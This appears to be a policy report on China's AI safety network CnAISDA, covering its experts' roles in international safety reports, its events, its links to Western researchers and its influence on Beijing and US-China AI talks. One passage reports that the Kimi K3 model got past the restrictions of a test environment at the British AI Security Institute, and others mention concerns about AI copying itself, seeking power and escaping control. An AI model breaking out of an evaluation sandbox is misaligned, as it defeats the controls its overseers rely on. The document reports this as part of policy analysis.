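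One of the new priorities concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify and which many leading Chinese developers release. Bengio and CnAISDA's spokesperson, Fu Ying, have disagreed about them. In February 2025 Fu defended open models against Bengio's warnings, arguing that they may be easier to misuse but that their openness helps people find problems. The 2026 report acknowledges that open-weight models benefit research, but it stresses that users can remove their safeguards and that a release is irreversible. Three of CnAISDA's named experts sat on the committee that reviewed this text, but this doesn't show that they reject Fu's view, since members could comment on the draft without agreeing to every sentence.

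Four of the steering committee's 14 members came from CnAISDA member institutions: Xue, Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhou. Their share of the seats rose only slightly, from 25 percent in 2025 to 29 percent, but their ties to CnAISDA became stronger. In 2025, only Xue had been both a committee member and a named expert; now Yao and Zhou were too. With Yao's arrival, the committee included all four scientists who had founded IDAIS.

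More seats did not necessarily mean more influence over the text. The planning committee designed the draft in 2025, but Bengio and colleagues say that the 2026 steering committee received a draft for comment along with everyone else. The three lead writers were Stephen Casper of Harvard, Sören Mindermann of Cambridge and Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI. Concordia AI also had Brian Tse on the steering committee and two people in the secretariat. Concordia AI, which does not belong to CnAISDA, therefore had the largest visible part of any Chinese organisation in producing the 2026 report.

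Among the contributors from member institutions who were not on the committee, only Xu Wei appeared in both years. Zeng Yi, BAAI and all the other Tsinghua contributors dropped out, while Shanghai AI Laboratory sent four people and CAICT two. Xu Jia, one of the laboratory's contributors, has a visible connection to CnAISDA's experts. I-AIIG reports that Xu Jia presented a model for grading AI safety capabilities in the same session as Xue Lan and Xu Wei.

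Of about 120 people in the 2026 report, 11 came from CnAISDA's member institutions, slightly fewer than the year before. The number of other Chinese participants grew. Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei and the AI security company RealAI each had a contributor, as did Fudan and Zhejiang universities. No mainland Chinese technology company had appeared in 2025. Singapore's organisers could evidently bring in Chinese developers as well as CnAISDA's research bodies.

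### How the reports credit national institutes

Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Xu Wei, all of whom CnAISDA presents as its experts, contributed to the Singapore Consensus. It lists Xue and Xu under Tsinghua and Zeng under the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so press reports that experts from China's AI safety institute took part in the 2025 meeting are correct only in a loose sense.

Press coverage is also an unreliable guide to what the Chinese participants said. Davies's Euronews article, *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*, quotes Xue calling the report "a promising sign that the global community is coming together". The page also shows a remark about rival governments and "nuclear blow-ups" under Xue's name, but the article's text attributes it to Tegmark.

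Several other countries' institutes do appear by name. The table shows how many contributors each had.

| Country or bloc | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 2 |
| Singapore | 1 | None |
| France | 1 | None |
| European Union (AI Office) | 1 | 1 |
| China | None | None |
| United States | None | None |
| Canada | None | None |

The simplest explanation for China's entry is that CnAISDA appears to have no staff of its own, while the British institute has employees who list it as their affiliation. CnAISDA's newness could also have played a part in April 2025, ten weeks after its launch, but not in May 2026, when it was fifteen months old.

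France's institute, INESIA, is also a network, but it was still credited in 2025, when Agnes Delaborde was listed under "France INESIA (LNE)", with her home institution in brackets. Xue could have been listed the same way, as "CnAISDA (Tsinghua University)". Nobody has publicly explained why he was not. The contributors may have chosen their own affiliations, or the organisers may have taken them from an invitation list. The Chinese participants may also have preferred to attend as academics.

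An institute can evidently be involved without being credited. Singapore's AI safety institute publishes the report on its own website, but no contributor in 2026 is listed under it. The lists therefore don't rule out that CnAISDA helped choose the Chinese participants or heard from them afterwards, but they provide no evidence that it did either.

A credit would not have made anyone an official representative, because both reports state that contributors express their views as individuals. This applies to the staff of the British, Japanese and Korean institutes as much as to Xue or Yao. But a British contributor returns to an institute where colleagues test models and can use the research agenda directly, while Xue returns to his posts at Tsinghua.

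## Do these links give CnAISDA a channel to Western researchers?

CnAISDA's leading figures have direct access to Western researchers, and some of the ideas in the network's founding document probably came from that contact. CnAISDA's own known activity consists of events, which foreigners attend. There is no public record of the network exchanging test results or doing joint work with a foreign institute.

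### Personal ties

The ties go beyond IDAIS and Singapore. Singer and colleagues record that Zeng Yi signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In May 2024, Yao and Xue co-wrote an article in *Science* with Bengio and others, warning of an "irreversible loss of human control" over AI systems. Xue and Zeng also appeared on a panel with the US senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, according to MIRI.

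None of these contacts depended on CnAISDA. Most came before it, and a Western scientist who wants Yao's opinion can write to him at Tsinghua. The network would add to them only if it could pass on what individuals can't, such as an institution's test results or an official question.

### The Paris initiative and the IDAIS proposals

The document that CnAISDA shared at its Paris launch makes six proposals for international cooperation. Several resemble proposals that IDAIS had already published.

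| Subject | Earlier IDAIS proposals | CnAISDA's Paris initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Red lines | Five specific limits (Beijing) | Scientists and governments should reach consensus on risks and red lines, but the text lists none |
| Thresholds | Registration of models and training runs above set levels (Beijing) | "Early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks |
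| Research money | At least a third of AI research budgets (Oxford and Beijing) | More investment in safety research, with no figure |
| National bodies | Domestic safety authorities that meet one another (Venice) | AI safety institutes that hold a dialogue on common risks and share best practices |
| Enforcement | International audits and loss of market access (Beijing) | A general aim of curbing the spread and operation of dangerous models |

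CnAISDA kept the subjects but not the figures or penalties. The preamble credits "various consensuses formed within the scientific community", and Yao told the launch audience that scientists had reached an international consensus. He had signed the IDAIS statement on red lines, whose title includes the word "consensus", so he may well have had that statement in mind, though the initiative never names IDAIS.

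Unlike the English text, the Chinese version refers to *further* building scientific consensus on red lines, which suggests that the drafters thought some consensus already existed. It also calls for early warning about dangerous systems without mentioning thresholds, so the commitment in the English text goes slightly further.

Other parts of the initiative follow Chinese foreign policy. CnAISDA wanted the United Nations to be the central platform for AI governance, and it wanted leading countries to help developing ones. According to the Institute for AI International Governance, Xue presented the network as a way to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, which the Chinese government issued in 2023.

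### Did the ideas spread through these contacts?

Singer and colleagues argue that ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems without a treaty, and that they spread best when they serve a country's own interests. In their account, a small group of Chinese scientists began worrying about catastrophic risks in the late 2010s. Joint statements with foreign colleagues in 2023 gave the subject legitimacy, and the new British and American institutes gave the group a model to copy. Several Chinese panelists at a BAAI conference in June 2024 responded warmly when Max Tegmark raised the possibility of a Chinese institute, and CnAISDA launched eight months later.

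Their clearest example is a set of company safety commitments. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks with risk thresholds. That December, China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance issued very similar commitments, which 17 Chinese companies signed. But the template came from a government summit, not from IDAIS. AI Frontiers also reported in October 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them.

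Besides adopting a text, Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing severe risks in July 2025, tested 18 models against it and used Inspect, the British institute's evaluation software. Inspect is freely available, so the laboratory didn't need a personal contact or CnAISDA to get it.

CnAISDA's ideas have other possible sources. A vice minister led the Chinese delegation to the Bletchley summit, where China signed a declaration warning of "catastrophic" harm. Officials could have picked up that concern there rather than from IDAIS. The example of other institutes clearly mattered too, because the Paris initiative cites their work on "evaluation, research, and standard setting", much the same three functions that the British institute had announced in 2023.

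Singer and colleagues think the Chinese government's main reason for backing CnAISDA was probably that it wanted to take part in global discussions. DigiChina saw CnAISDA as a response to China's exclusion from the institutes' network. Geopolitechs, a newsletter whose author attended side events in Paris, reported that the Chinese delegation saw that network as an attempt to standardise model testing within the West.

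Some of the ideas also originated in China. Fu Ying led work on principles for safe and controllable AI in 2019. In 2021, two years before IDAIS, an advisory body that Xue chaired published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control.

The wish for a seat explains why Beijing supported a mostly outward-facing body whose website, as of late 2025, existed only in English, but not why that body warned of existential risk. France and India had announced their institutes a month earlier without discussing whether advanced AI might escape control, and China could have done the same. The most likely reason it didn't is that CnAISDA's experts included Yao, Xue and Zeng, who had spent years discussing such risks with foreign colleagues. IDAIS was one of several places where they did so, and its influence can't be separated from that of the others.

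### Events under CnAISDA's own name

The Paris launch drew more than 60 AI specialists. The two Western speakers were Tegmark and Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. The audience included people from Oxford, Cambridge, Berkeley, the Brookings Institution and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Cass-Beggs thought that the UN's role in extreme risks was limited and that managing them depended more on coordination among the countries with the most advanced systems, so he was not simply endorsing his hosts' initiative. The organisers' account names nobody from a foreign AI safety institute.

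In her *South China Morning Post* article the next day, Fu Ying doubted that scientific cooperation had good prospects amid geopolitical tension, but she wanted the leading AI powers to make an exception for catastrophic risks. She also objected to Bengio's warnings about open models. Five months later both signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai, so they stayed in contact despite disagreeing publicly about an issue commercially important to China.

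In July 2025, CnAISDA organised a three-hour session at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to Concordia AI, it was the first of the conference's main sessions to focus explicitly on safety. Hinton, Bengio and David Patterson, another Turing Award winner, spoke alongside Yao and Xue. CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. The organisers also released a new version of the Chinese companies' safety commitments, which added a promise to join global dialogues and share practices for assessing risk. AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek, which had signed the first version, was missing from the second round.

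The most recent known event was a closed-door dialogue on frontier AI and critical infrastructure on 18 July 2026, again during the World AI Conference. More than 70 people attended. Yao discussed the risks of misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and the erosion of human thinking, and described his team's work on automated testing. He argued for shared standards and reproducible evaluations. Xue spoke about assessing national AI capabilities, and Xu Wei spoke about safety benchmarks.

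The Institute for AI International Governance reports that the foreign participants included members of conference delegations from Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India. CnAISDA's audience also included science officials from foreign embassies. But the account names none of the foreigners, and all the speakers it names are Chinese. The conference was about trade and technology, so a British delegate may have no connection with the British institute.

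The subjects were evaluation methods, mutual recognition of standards and the role of safety institutes, all of which suit cooperation between institutes. The organisers reported no joint test, agreement or planned follow-up.

Published accounts of CnAISDA up to December 2026 also record no such result, and none mentions CnAISDA joining the international group of institutes. This doesn't prove that neither happened, and institutes may exchange information privately. But CnAISDA presents itself as China's representative to foreign institutes, so it would have good reason to announce a joint test or admission to their group. In July 2026 it promised only to "further strengthen exchanges and cooperation" with them.

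Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the restrictions of a test environment at the British AI Security Institute that August, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The institute might have used a working channel to share this finding with Chinese evaluators, who would want to know about it. There is no public sign that it told CnAISDA, or that CnAISDA asked.

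### Obstacles, and the case for informal contact

The US trade listing of BAAI still permits conversation, but a joint test may require sharing software, methods or access to models. AI Frontiers pointed out that the exact limits are unclear for a technical subject like AI, so a cautious American institution may avoid BAAI altogether. The listing does not cover the other seven members, but a foreign partner might still worry about what it shares with a network that includes BAAI.

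American policy was discouraging in other ways. At the summit where CnAISDA launched, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". The founding director of the American institute had just resigned. Washington had promised the institutes' network $11 million, including $3.8 million through an aid agency that the new administration largely dismantled. Members of Congress also proposed restrictions on AI research with China.

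By late 2026, the American and Chinese governments were talking about AI again, but relations remained unsettled. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported in November that new American limits on AI chips were one source of strain. At that month's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

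CnAISDA's reliance on a few people is also a weakness. Yao and Xue spoke at all three events described above and took part in both IDAIS and the Singapore Consensus, so the same two men account for much of the apparent breadth of these links. CnAISDA could lose many of the contacts if they retired. And since the network has no known staff, a foreign institute with a technical question has nobody obvious to send it to.

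Informal contact lets scientists meet even when their governments aren't speaking, an advantage that a better-funded body might lose. During the 2025 World AI Conference, Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment, two groups at Oxford and two Tsinghua institutes held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI, agreeing not to disclose who said what. Fourteen months later, the US and Chinese governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Nobody has shown that the workshop led to the channel, and the nuclear hotline was an obvious precedent, but experts from both countries had discussed the problem before officials took it up. The Tsinghua institutes co-hosted the workshop under their own names, and Concordia AI does not list CnAISDA among the organisers.

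In an October newspaper column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) proposes direct channels through which companies and researchers in the two countries could share safety information. The proposal came 20 months after CnAISDA's launch, which suggests that the network had not met the need.

### Does the channel reach decision-makers in Beijing?

CnAISDA's experts have some access to power, notably through Xue's advisory role and CAICT's ministry. Whether their views change policy is harder to establish.

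The most important evidence from 2026 is Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference on 17 July. He called for early warning and emergency response systems and said that China must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies said this was Xi's first known AI-specific reference to loss of control. CnAISDA had asked for early warning 17 months before the speech.

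But Xi had other sources for the idea. In April 2025, the official summary of a Politburo study session on AI already called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Zheng Nanning, a scientist and former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed that session. He is not among CnAISDA's identified experts, and his university is not one of its eight members. Three months after the briefing, he warned publicly that AI in charge of its own training could exceed human control, so at least one prominent adviser with no known tie to the network shares its concerns.

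In September 2024, five months before CnAISDA's launch, China's cyberspace regulator had also warned in a framework that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. Two of the red lines IDAIS had proposed in Beijing that March cover copying and power-seeking. This overlap supports Zhang Ya-Qin's claim that the government consulted IDAIS statements, although such scenarios were already common in the international literature. The regulator expanded the framework in 2025. In May 2026, it and other bodies issued guidelines for AI agents that list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. No published account connects CnAISDA with any of these texts.

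The specialists in DigiChina's collection give other explanations. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, thinks that Beijing takes the risks of advanced models more seriously now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier, and that it has more reason to show foreign audiences it shares their concerns. Arcesati doubts that Chinese leaders mean quite the same thing by "control" as Western safety researchers do, since in Chinese policy the word can also refer to political control or cybersecurity.

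The government may also influence the network. In September 2026, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. CnAISDA had held its dialogue on that subject two months earlier. The dialogue may have helped alert officials, but the Chinese and American governments were already at odds over the cybersecurity risks of advanced models, and CnAISDA may have chosen the subject because it already mattered to Beijing.

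Beijing has built a separate organisation for its wider AI diplomacy, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. It opened in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 founding countries, including Russia, Brazil and Pakistan, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). It appeals mainly to developing countries, so it doesn't replace a network aimed at safety institutes, but it has far more visible political support.

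The new official talks with Washington are a more direct test of CnAISDA's standing. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed to the talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led a round in New York that September, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes as part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations. Senior economic officials therefore run the dialogue, and no known CnAISDA expert has a public role in it.

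CnAISDA's members could still be useful to the talks, because some of them test models. Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the Shenzhen meeting, he announced an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Days earlier, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel.
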